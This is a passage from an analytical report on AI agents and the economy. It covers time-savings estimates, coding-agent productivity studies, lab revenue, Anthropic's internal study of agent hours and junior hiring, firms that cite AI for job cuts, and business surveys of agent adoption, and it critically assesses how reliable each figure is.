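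Yang and colleagues also estimate that Computer cut the time to complete a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36. This estimate is much less reliable because both figures use assumed rather than measured times for human work. The 36 minutes is Computer's average running time plus an assumed ten minutes for a person to write the request and review the result. To get the 269 minutes, they counted the actions Computer took and assumed how long each would take by hand, such as five minutes for a command, ten for editing a file and 15 for creating one.

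This method counts everything the agent did as work the person would otherwise have done by hand. Suppose someone asks which accounting software suits a small firm. Search gives a short answer, which may be all the person needs. If Computer produces a comparison spreadsheet and a slide deck, the method counts both, even if the person would never have made them. Yang and colleagues also included only Computer sessions that used tools for carrying out work, which leaves out requests for which Search was just as good.

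As a check, they had a language model estimate the manual time from the request alone, and it gave an average of 227 minutes. They calculate that Computer would still save time if the manual times alone were up to seven times too high, or if checking alone took up to 24 times as long as assumed. The saving nearly disappears if manual times are three times too high and checking takes an hour, because a task then takes 90 minutes with Search and 86 with Computer. An hour of checking is plausible for some of this work. The average Computer session contained 5.3 messages from the user, so ten minutes allows less than two minutes to write each one and read the response.

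The records suggest that people attempt different work with an agent. In a separate sample, 59% of people's Computer requests fell outside their main occupation, compared with 50% of their Search requests. A manager who builds a small website with Computer may have saved a designer's fee, or may have built something nobody would have paid for. These two cases have different implications for employment, but researchers can't tell them apart from the logs.

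### From more code to finished software

Software is the only field in which public records show what happens to the work after the agent has finished. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main program. Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied what happened when the code editor Cursor made its agent the default. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written by Schulz and published by Cursor, reports that companies already using the editor merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that didn't use it.

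The additional changes were not obviously worse. Programmers didn't reverse merged changes significantly more often, and the changes were about as large as before. But companies that chose Cursor early may have been growing faster than the others anyway.

The study also found that experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often than junior ones. Schulz suggests they may be better at directing it or more confident in judging its output. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the slowdown in METR's first trial, where developers worked on code they knew extremely well.

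In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the work to later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to identify when each developer adopted an AI tool. They then compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, because current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

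| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents used alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

If the averages for agents applied to a single developer, each release would contain about seven times as many changed lines as before. Some of that increase is padding, because agents tend to write longer code than people. Releases may also have become larger or better, which a count of releases would miss. Still, Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the decline down the table to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches each step and the human effort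 at that step. With that value, the earlier formula for bottleneck tasks would limit output to 3.4 times its old level even if agents did 60% of the work infinitely fast.

People might adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. People who adopted Docker made about 23% more commits in the long run, so this bias could explain only a modest part of the 109% increase among people who adopted agents.

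The averages reflect occasional programmers more than full-time ones. The least active quarter of programmers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, increased their commits by 217%. The most active quarter, who had averaged about 21, increased theirs by 62%. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives an overall increase of about 70%. Employers of professional programmers can probably expect an increase closer to 62%.

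Better models seem to have increased the effect. Among early adopters of Claude Code, commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenRouter's agentic share nearly doubled between November and December, which fits the same explanation. Later agents may also take over more of the reviewing and releasing, which would narrow the gap between code and finished software.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the additional software in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for internal use, where agents could be saving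 money without producing anything for sale.

### Revenue as a check on demand

Revenue shows whether customers are paying for this use. Companies often quote it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's alone was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a regulatory filing cited in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic warns in the same filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

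OpenAI's figure is less certain. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts it at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion below earlier reports. The two companies also count revenue differently, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董), which cites Bloomberg. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100, while OpenAI would record $80. Investors who tried to convert one company's figures to the other's method concluded that they didn't have enough information. Anthropic's method measures demand better because it includes everything the customer paid.

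Run rates are also much higher than the revenue companies book. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, although its run rate had passed $9 billion by the end of the year. Fast growth can produce such a gap, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the run rate was inflated. If a company's run rate grows by the same percentage each month, from $1 billion to $9 billion over a year, it will book only about $3.6 billion in that year, because most of the growth comes late.

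The revenue confirms that demand has grown quickly, though much more slowly than the token counts suggest. The two companies' run rate rose 3.5-fold, while OpenRouter's total tokens rose about 12-fold between January and August, and its agentic tokens about 30-fold. Cheaper tokens and OpenRouter's own expansion probably explain much of the difference. Revenue also includes spending on wasteful use, such as when an employee runs agents for hours to climb a company ranking.

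Revenue can also be used to check the earlier estimate of about 20 million full-time agents worldwide. The two companies' latest run rates add up to $131 billion a year. If all of that were spent on agents at $3.25 an hour, the average for Claude Code users, it would pay for 21 million agents working 160 hours a month. At $13.40 an hour, the average in Migdal's project, it would pay for 5 million. Much of the money is spent on chatbots, which inflates both figures. But they leave out every other AI company, including the sellers of cheap open models, and subscribers can get far more agent hours for their money than these prices imply.

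## Case studies of firms that use agents heavily

Usage logs usually end when an agent delivers its work, but an employer can see whether output rose afterwards and how many people it still needed. The most detailed account is Anthropic's study of its own staff, published in October 2026. Anthropic followed it in November with interviews at 58 of its customers. Because Anthropic sells agents, it has a commercial interest in the findings of both. Several other firms have blamed AI for job cuts, and the evidence supports some of those explanations better than others.

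### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and job interview scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic published only totals and charts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

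By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to one. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, defines agent hours as the time agents and their helper agents spend generating text and using tools in sessions that employees start. Waits of more than 30 minutes don't count. The ratios assume that every employee works 40 hours a week. If the true average were 50, the company-wide ratio would be 4.8.

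The figure therefore measures running time rather than the time a session stays open, but the definition leaves unclear whether waits shorter than 30 minutes count. Including them could change the ratio a great deal, because agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for a person. If short waits count and make up 80% of the recorded hours, the agents were active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. The true ratio is between 1.2 and six, and probably nearer six if Wilmers and colleagues counted only generation and tool use.

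Press accounts also disagree about when agents first worked more hours than people. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, gives May. 华尔街见闻 explains that the March date covers both employee-directed and autonomous agents, so March is the right date for all agents. The May date might refer to employee-directed agents alone, which would have overtaken people later. The August figure of six leaves out autonomous agents, so the total for all agents was higher.

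### Waiting for people

Wilmers and colleagues conclude from the waiting time that human attention has become the bottleneck. The 80% figure is a share of all session time, although the summary at the top of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article calls it a share of delays. It matches the earlier example of a person whose 20 agents each ran for 20 minutes in every 100.

But an agent also waits when its user is at lunch or has lost interest in the task. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs almost nothing, unlike an idle employee on salary, so a firm could reasonably let its agents wait most of the time. To establish that attention limits output, Anthropic would have to show that people with more time to respond get more useful work from their agents.

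The interviews give better evidence that attention is scarce. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they were bleeding. Hochstein links this to research on automation from two decades ago, which argued that a machine working with people needs some model of what they are doing and what they intend to do. Without one, an agent can't judge whether its question is worth interrupting someone for.

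Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, which means directing and monitoring agents. Its share of their interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. These estimates come from running an automatic classifier on 2,000 one-line chat summaries to detect activities such as writing instructions for agents, planning their work and building dashboards to track it. Some employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and some review their agents' performance.

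The 22% is a share of employees' sessions with Claude, though Bot Mutiny reports it as a share of their time. Someone who spends half the week in those sessions and 22% of them on meta-work spends 11% of the week on it, or about four and a half hours. Reading agents' output outside a session and discussing it with colleagues would add to this. In an April staff survey, 20% of answers to an open question about how AI had changed daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claude.

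The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Anthropic's growth probably explains part of the increase, since a larger company needs more coordination, and sales and recruiting staff tend to spend more time in meetings than engineers do. But meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Agents may have sped up writing code more than they sped up agreeing on what to build.

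### Output per engineer

Around June 2026, engineers at Anthropic were making 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. This is a much larger increase than Demirer, Musolff and Yang found outside the company, where agents raised commits by 62% among the most active programmers. Newer models could explain some of the gap, and so could Anthropic's practice of building its workflows around agents. Engineers may also have started saving their work in smaller pieces, which would raise the number of commits without producing more software.

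To separate the effect of agents from other changes at the company, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. They counted engineers as adopters from their first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method, two-way fixed effects, controls for lasting differences between people and for changes that affect everyone in the same month.

Suppose an engineer goes from 20 commits a month to 60 after adopting agents, while a colleague without agents goes from 20 to 30 over the same period. The method attributes 30 of the adopter's 40 extra commits to agents, because the colleague's increase suggests that the adopter would have made the other ten anyway. At Anthropic, commits rose quickly after adoption, and the increase was statistically significant.

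The method can't account for engineers who adopt agents just as a big coding project begins. The comparison group, engineers who had not run five sessions in a month, was also unusual at a company like Anthropic and may have consisted of people whose jobs involve little coding. Agents may also have reduced this group's output by giving them more of the adopters' code to review and less time to write their own, in which case the gap between the groups overstates the adopters' gain. The Docker comparison by Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggests that timing alone explains only a modest part of such increases, though their programmers worked in very different settings.

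To check whether the agents' code was worse, Wilmers and colleagues also compared it with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and folder. They measured how much of the code engineers deleted within 90 days, how much they deleted to fix bugs, and how often they explicitly reversed a change. They also counted unreliable tests and notes such as "TODO" that mark unfinished work. According to PyTorchKR, agents' code and handwritten code did not differ in how often people deleted or reversed them.

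This comparison is careful because it holds constant the programmer and roughly the part of the program, but it can't control for the difficulty of the task. Engineers may keep the hardest changes for themselves. If so, the agent's code should have survived better than theirs, and equal survival could mean that the agent's work was worse. Ninety days is also too short to catch problems that appear only when someone tries to extend the program a year later. And engineers who can't read most of what their agents write may leave bad code in place because they haven't noticed it.

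In other departments, lawyers also processed more contracts, data scientists ran more queries, and sales staff closed more deals. One account manager estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records, and another employee had time for 30% more client meetings. But demand for Anthropic's products was growing extremely fast, which makes deals easier to close with or without agents. Contracts per lawyer also rise if a growing company sends more contracts to the same legal team.

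Revenue per employee is a poor measure of what agents contribute. In its fifth year, Anthropic had two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google and Meta did at the same age, after adjusting for inflation. But an AI company spends much of its revenue on computing, so less of each dollar pays for work done by its staff.

### Fewer juniors in a growing company

Junior employees (those in the lower job grades, whatever their age) made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Outside the technical departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff, PyTorchKR reports.

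Anthropic may have at least as many junior engineers as before, despite these falling shares. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% of the total to 56%. The table applies those figures to a company that starts with 1,000 people.

| Group | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
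| All employees | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 times |
| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 | 2.8 times |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 | 1.8 times |
| Other technical staff | 482 | 1,445 | 3.0 times |

The shares cover a slightly longer period than the tripling, but on these numbers, the company still added juniors. It had about 118 fewer than if their share had stayed at 21%. Juniors' share of hires fell by two thirds, so the number hired each month is falling if technical hiring has less than tripled, and rising if it has more than tripled.

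The timing suggests that agents contributed to the fall in juniors' share of hires. In January 2026, soon after the models improved, the teams that used Claude most began to discuss needing fewer juniors. By April, engineering and research teams had made lower-grade hiring a low priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people. The number of juniors also grew more slowly in roles that used Claude for more complex work. However, the fall is measured from early 2025, before many of these events, and a company that has become famous and rich can attract experienced people who would not have applied earlier.

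What managers look for in candidates has changed, according to an automatic classification of the scorecards of several thousand people hired since 2024. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs and from 7% to 28% for others. For technical jobs, managers also wrote more about autonomy and judgment and less about specialist knowledge. Hochstein points out that junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which agents can now do, while firms don't yet trust agents to work as independently as senior engineers.

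When agents took over employees' work at Anthropic, the employees generally moved to other jobs in the company. A team that wrote short texts for the company's website, including Claude's greetings to users, began using AI to write them in the spring of 2026. The team then switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Anthropic has many vacancies for them because it is tripling in size, but a shrinking company may have none.

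Wilmers and colleagues list measures Anthropic is taking for its staff, such as giving them shares, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people to new ones. They concede that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires", since protecting current employees doesn't help people who never get hired. They also call for government support with retraining and income.

### Can other firms expect the same?

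Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. Anthropic would benefit from persuading investors that its product can do a great deal of work, and this could have influenced which results it published and emphasised. The objection is weaker for results that might put customers off, such as the 80% waiting time and the volume of text that nobody can read. The fall in junior hiring is harder to classify because it is bad publicity among young workers but appeals to employers who want to cut costs.

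The price of agents is one reason to doubt that Anthropic is a "leading indicator" for the wider economy, as Wilmers and colleagues suggest it may be. Six agent hours for each hour an employee works would cost $19.50 at the average for Claude Code users given earlier, and about $80 at the average in Migdal's project. Over a 160-hour month, a firm paying those rates would spend between $3,100 and $12,900 per employee, while Uber caps spending on each tool at $1,500. Anthropic uses its own models, so it pays for computing but not a seller's profit margin.

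Its staff also build AI for a living and can use new models early. Software, where agents have advanced furthest, is an unusually large part of its business. As prices fall, other firms may eventually reach the same ratio of agent hours to employee hours, but they may not get the same output. Many also won't be growing fast enough to avoid layoffs.

The study acknowledges the main weaknesses of its productivity estimates, which are that "tool adoption is not random" and that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". It also covers only one company. Repeating it at firms that don't sell AI would address that limitation.

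### One company's figures over 15 months

In August 2025, before the agents that most firms now use came out, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews (Anthropic, 2025). On average, employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

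| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Work in which employees said they used Claude | 59% |
| August 2025 | Work that most employees said they could fully delegate | 0–20% |
| May 2026 | Merged code written by Claude | More than 80% |
| August 2026 | Agent hours per employee hour | 6 |
| September 2026 | AI research and development led by Claude | 26% |

The survey's 50% can't be compared directly with the fivefold rise in commits, because it is based on people's own estimates of their productivity, while commits measure only one kind of output from one group. The open-source developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own staff could have made a similar mistake. To support their estimates, the company cites a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day after it adopted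 Claude Code.

About 27% of the work that employees did with Claude, including dashboards and small repairs, would not have happened without it. The survey would have overstated the benefit if it had counted this work at full value, because nobody had previously thought it worth the time. Some employees spent longer on tasks when they used Claude, either because they had to clean up its code or because they kept working on problems they would otherwise have abandoned.

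The share of code that Claude writes comes from another Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself*. The State of AI, a news site, criticises people who have taken the figure to mean that 80% of engineers have moved to agents. The figure also doesn't show that engineers write less code by hand than before, though at Anthropic they probably do. If a team's output rises fivefold while its people write as much by hand as before, the agents' share is 80%.

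The 26% is lower because leading research involves more than writing code. Someone has to choose the question, judge the results and decide what to try next. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish the share of AI research that AI performs, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators check such figures.

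METR reviewed Anthropic in autumn 2026 and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent speedup in the company's progress, according to a summary by Globaia. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

### Interviews at 58 client companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 anonymous interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude, including hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. Three of the people who wrote Anthropic's study of its own staff conducted the interviews. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for their variety, so percentages from this group don't apply to the economy as a whole.

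*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Most of these expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Only two companies described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten said they were hiring more, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

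One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it set up an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries. The executives presumably learned this the same way, and the company has not explained who will have this skill in ten years.

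Reduced hiring can shrink a workforce without any layoffs. If 15% of a firm's employees leave each year and it replaces half of them, it shrinks by 7.5% a year. After a little over three years it is 22% smaller, the same reduction that ClickUp made at once. Reduced hiring mostly hurts people who would have applied for the vacancies, and they are unlikely to know that AI was the reason.

Planned hiring is a less certain measure than layoffs because it depends on what a manager thinks the company would have done without AI. A manager who wanted ten new reviewers might have got budget for only three, even without AI. The interviews don't show how many of the planned jobs were eliminated by AI and how many would never have been funded.

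The finding of few layoffs refers to employees in the United States. Many of the companies had cut back on contractors, particularly overseas. Faisal reports that the researchers see this as a possible early warning for the international business-services industry. When a firm ends a contract, people at the contractor may lose their jobs without the firm announcing any layoffs.

Most uses of AI raised output rather than cutting costs. The researchers could classify about 100 pieces of software that employees had built with AI. Of these, 80% automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software. Much of this software would never reach an app store, which supports the earlier suggestion that counting new apps misses some of the benefit.

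The most valuable uses of agents involved reorganising work. Some companies gave one employee responsibility for a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to the steps that now limited output, such as reviewing code or deciding which customers to pursue, which is consistent with models of bottleneck tasks.

The interviews are weak evidence of how much reorganisation is worth, though, because the companies described their gains and nobody measured them. Firms that reorganise are also likely to be better managed and more committed to AI than firms that don't. Customers whose projects failed may also be less willing to talk to the supplier about them.

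Several companies met resistance, including from experts who did not always want to provide the knowledge an automated process needed. Some tasks got no faster. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, highlights Anthropic's warning that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. At one firm, enthusiastic employees sent the IT department long instructions that Claude had written, including a seven-page set, which saved the employees time but gave their IT colleagues more to read.

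These results are much milder than the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. They are closer to the view of Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, who wrote in July that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). But reduced hiring takes time to show up in employment figures, so Amodei's prediction could still come true even if McCrory was right in July.

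### Job cuts that employers attributed to AI

Other companies have been more willing to cut jobs, or at least to name AI as the reason. WiseTech, an Australian logistics software company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years in what it called a "deep AI transformation". Switzer, an Australian financial news site, reports that teams in product development and customer service would shrink by up to half. Some of the cuts may be due to WiseTech's purchase of the American software company E2open the year before, since companies often cut overlapping jobs after an acquisition. The announcement also shows what WiseTech expected of AI rather than what AI had already done, because the cuts were planned over two years.

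Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, also announced job cuts in February 2026, reducing its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey said that AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. Critics replied that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Even after the cuts, it was more than 50% larger than at the end of 2019, when it had about 3,800 employees. Both explanations could be true, since an overstaffed firm can cut jobs without agents, and Block may have cut more because it had them.

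Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed his company to reduce its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff to other departments, such as sales, so fewer people lost their jobs than the drop of about 4,000 suggests. Salesforce sells customer-service agents to other businesses, so Benioff's claim also promoted its own product.

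Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person. An estimate such as 700 depends on which enquiries the software handles. If it answers the easy ones, as the agent in Alibaba's trial did, dividing its number of chats by the average for a person overstates how many people it replaces.

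In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to make 45 call-centre workers redundant, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised and let all the workers keep their jobs.

The reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank show that managers can cut jobs before they know whether the software has reduced the need for people. Both cases involved earlier systems, so they don't show that today's agents would fail at the same work. Commonwealth Bank's cuts covered 45 jobs, far fewer than Block's 4,000, but the bank's explanation was much easier to check because it made a specific claim about the number of calls, and the people who answered the phones knew it was wrong.

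## Surveys of firms and workers

The companies in these case studies chose to publicise their use of agents or agreed to be interviewed. Surveys also reach companies that did neither, but many surveys cover AI in general and don't separate agents from chatbots.

### A quarter of American firms

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Until October, the bureau's examples of AI included "virtual agents" and voice recognition, so businesses that said yes could have been using anything from a customer-service chatbot to a team of coding agents.

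Large firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages six surveys up to early October and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99, 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with one to four. Use varies just as widely by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail.

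The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, which raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). A law firm whose staff only drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series therefore makes the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The rate went from 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.2% and then 25.0%. Both changes were smaller than the 1.4-point fall between two surveys in January and February, when the wording stayed the same, so the new name had no visible effect.

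Only about 10% of businesses, or about 117,000, responded to a longer set of AI questions that the bureau asked last winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

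European firms seem to use AI at a similar rate to American ones. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023, with Denmark highest at 42%. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, so its figure isn't exactly comparable with the American one.

### Hours of use and time saved

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming regularly survey American workers on whether and how much they use generative AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Workers used AI for 6.3% of all work hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours. If all employed adults work 40 hours a week, the average user spends about 6.4 hours a week with AI and saves about 2.2 hours.

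The Census Bureau asked a similar question in a household survey in March 2026. About 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The survey asked those who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it.

| Time saved in the past week | Share of users |
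|---|---|
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |
| None | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The lower rows of the table come from Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The average saving in those rows is about two hours, using the midpoint of each range and six hours for the top group, which is close to the 2.2 hours in the other survey. Workers' answers are therefore consistent across the two surveys, but they could all be overestimating the savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

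The share of hours saved rose from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2%. If workers used all of that extra time productively, it would have raised output per hour by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Time saved has grown more slowly than time spent using AI. An hour of AI-assisted work saved about 23 minutes in 2024 and about 21 in 2026.

Survey questions about hours of AI use were designed for chatbots and are poorly suited to agents. If a worker starts an agent and then goes to a two-hour meeting, it is unclear whether those two hours count as AI-assisted. At Anthropic, where agents run for six hours per employee hour, counting such hours or leaving them out would completely change the result.

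### KPMG's stages of agent use

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI, surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries between 19 February and 17 March 2026 for *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026*. About three quarters worked for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The press has often quoted the survey's finding that 14% of companies were deploying agents and 9% were coordinating several across their work. Lazzaro, for example, uses both figures to show how far ahead ClickUp is.

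These figures are easy to misread because each is one stage on a scale. The full scale, as given by the news site TechInformed, is:

| Stage | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Exploring agents | 22% |
| Piloting | 17% |
| Deploying | 14% |
| Scaling across several functions | 18% |
| Developing or implementing multi-agent systems | 17% |
| Orchestrating agents across workflows | 9% |

The 14% excludes companies that have moved on from deploying agents to scaling them. The share that had at least started deploying agents was 58%, about four times the usually quoted 14%. KPMG's press release, *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), reports 32% deploying and scaling agents and 27% orchestrating them, a total of 59%. It describes all 27% as already orchestrating agents, but most of them were still developing or implementing multi-agent systems.

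KPMG's American branch runs a separate quarterly survey of executives. It reported that 54% of companies were deploying agents in the first quarter and 62% in the third. KPMG's third-quarter page describes the 62% in one place as companies deploying agents and in another as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them, so the figure may include companies that have not yet deployed any. The page also reports that the share developing or implementing multi-agent systems rose from 6% to 25% in one quarter. Some companies may have moved that fast, but executives may also have started to use the term "multi-agent" more loosely.

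### McKinsey and Microsoft

McKinsey's self-funded annual survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June 2026, weighted by their country's share of world GDP. McKinsey asked "To what extent is your organization using AI agents" for each business function. It defined agents as AI systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which excludes ordinary chatbots.

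Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Tinkoff and colleagues report much lower rates for individual functions, with a maximum of 12% for IT departments, so a typical company that is scaling agents is doing so in only a few functions. Among respondents who use AI themselves, 80% said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had raised their organisation's profits, about the same as in 2025.

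Microsoft hired the research firm Edelman Data x Intelligence to survey 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries between February and April 2026. The survey excluded anyone who never used AI at work. In its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, Microsoft classifies 16% of the respondents as "Frontier Professionals", meaning they reported using agents for complex or multi-step work, regularly redesigning their workflows around AI, and taking part in shared AI practices at their company.

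The 16% is a share of AI users, so if 70% of knowledge workers use AI, it would be about 11% of all knowledge workers. But some people use agents for multi-step work without meeting the other two conditions, so the share who use agents is probably higher. Microsoft sells both agents and the software they work in. It also gave each country the same weight, so the Netherlands counts as much as India.

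Microsoft also reports from its own records that the number of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold in the year to March 2026. An agent is active if someone uses it on at least one day in 28, or if it completes one run by itself. This measure is better than counting every agent that staff have ever configured, but Microsoft publishes only the growth rate.

In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, 20% said that AI now does at least one task they used to hand to a colleague or contractor (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). The task may be small, and the colleague may not have wanted it. This kind of replacement is hard to detect in surveys of employers because workers may never tell their managers about it.

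### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main results in rough order, from the loosest question to the strictest.

| What counts | Share of whom | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI at work at least a few times a year | US employees | 50% | The Common Sense |
| Regular AI use in at least one function | Respondents' organisations, worldwide | Nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
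| AI use in any function in the past two weeks | US firms | 25% | Kent Applied |
| Generative AI use for work in the past week | US employed adults | 39% | FRED Blog |
| AI use every day | US employees | 13% | The Common Sense |
| At least deploying agents | Mostly large companies | 58% | KPMG |
| AI doing a task that once went to another person | US employed adults | 20% | Epoch AI |
| Scaling agents in at least one function | Large organisations / smaller ones | 40% / 22% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
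| Advanced agent use and redesigned workflows | Knowledge workers who use AI | 16% | Microsoft |
| Orchestrating agents across workflows | Mostly large companies | 9% | KPMG |

Within a single survey, a stricter question about AI use gives a lower result. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* reports that half of employees in the Gallup poll cited earlier used AI at least a few times a year, but only 28% used it at least a few times a week. This pattern doesn't always hold between surveys, because they also differ in whom they ask and how they weight the answers.

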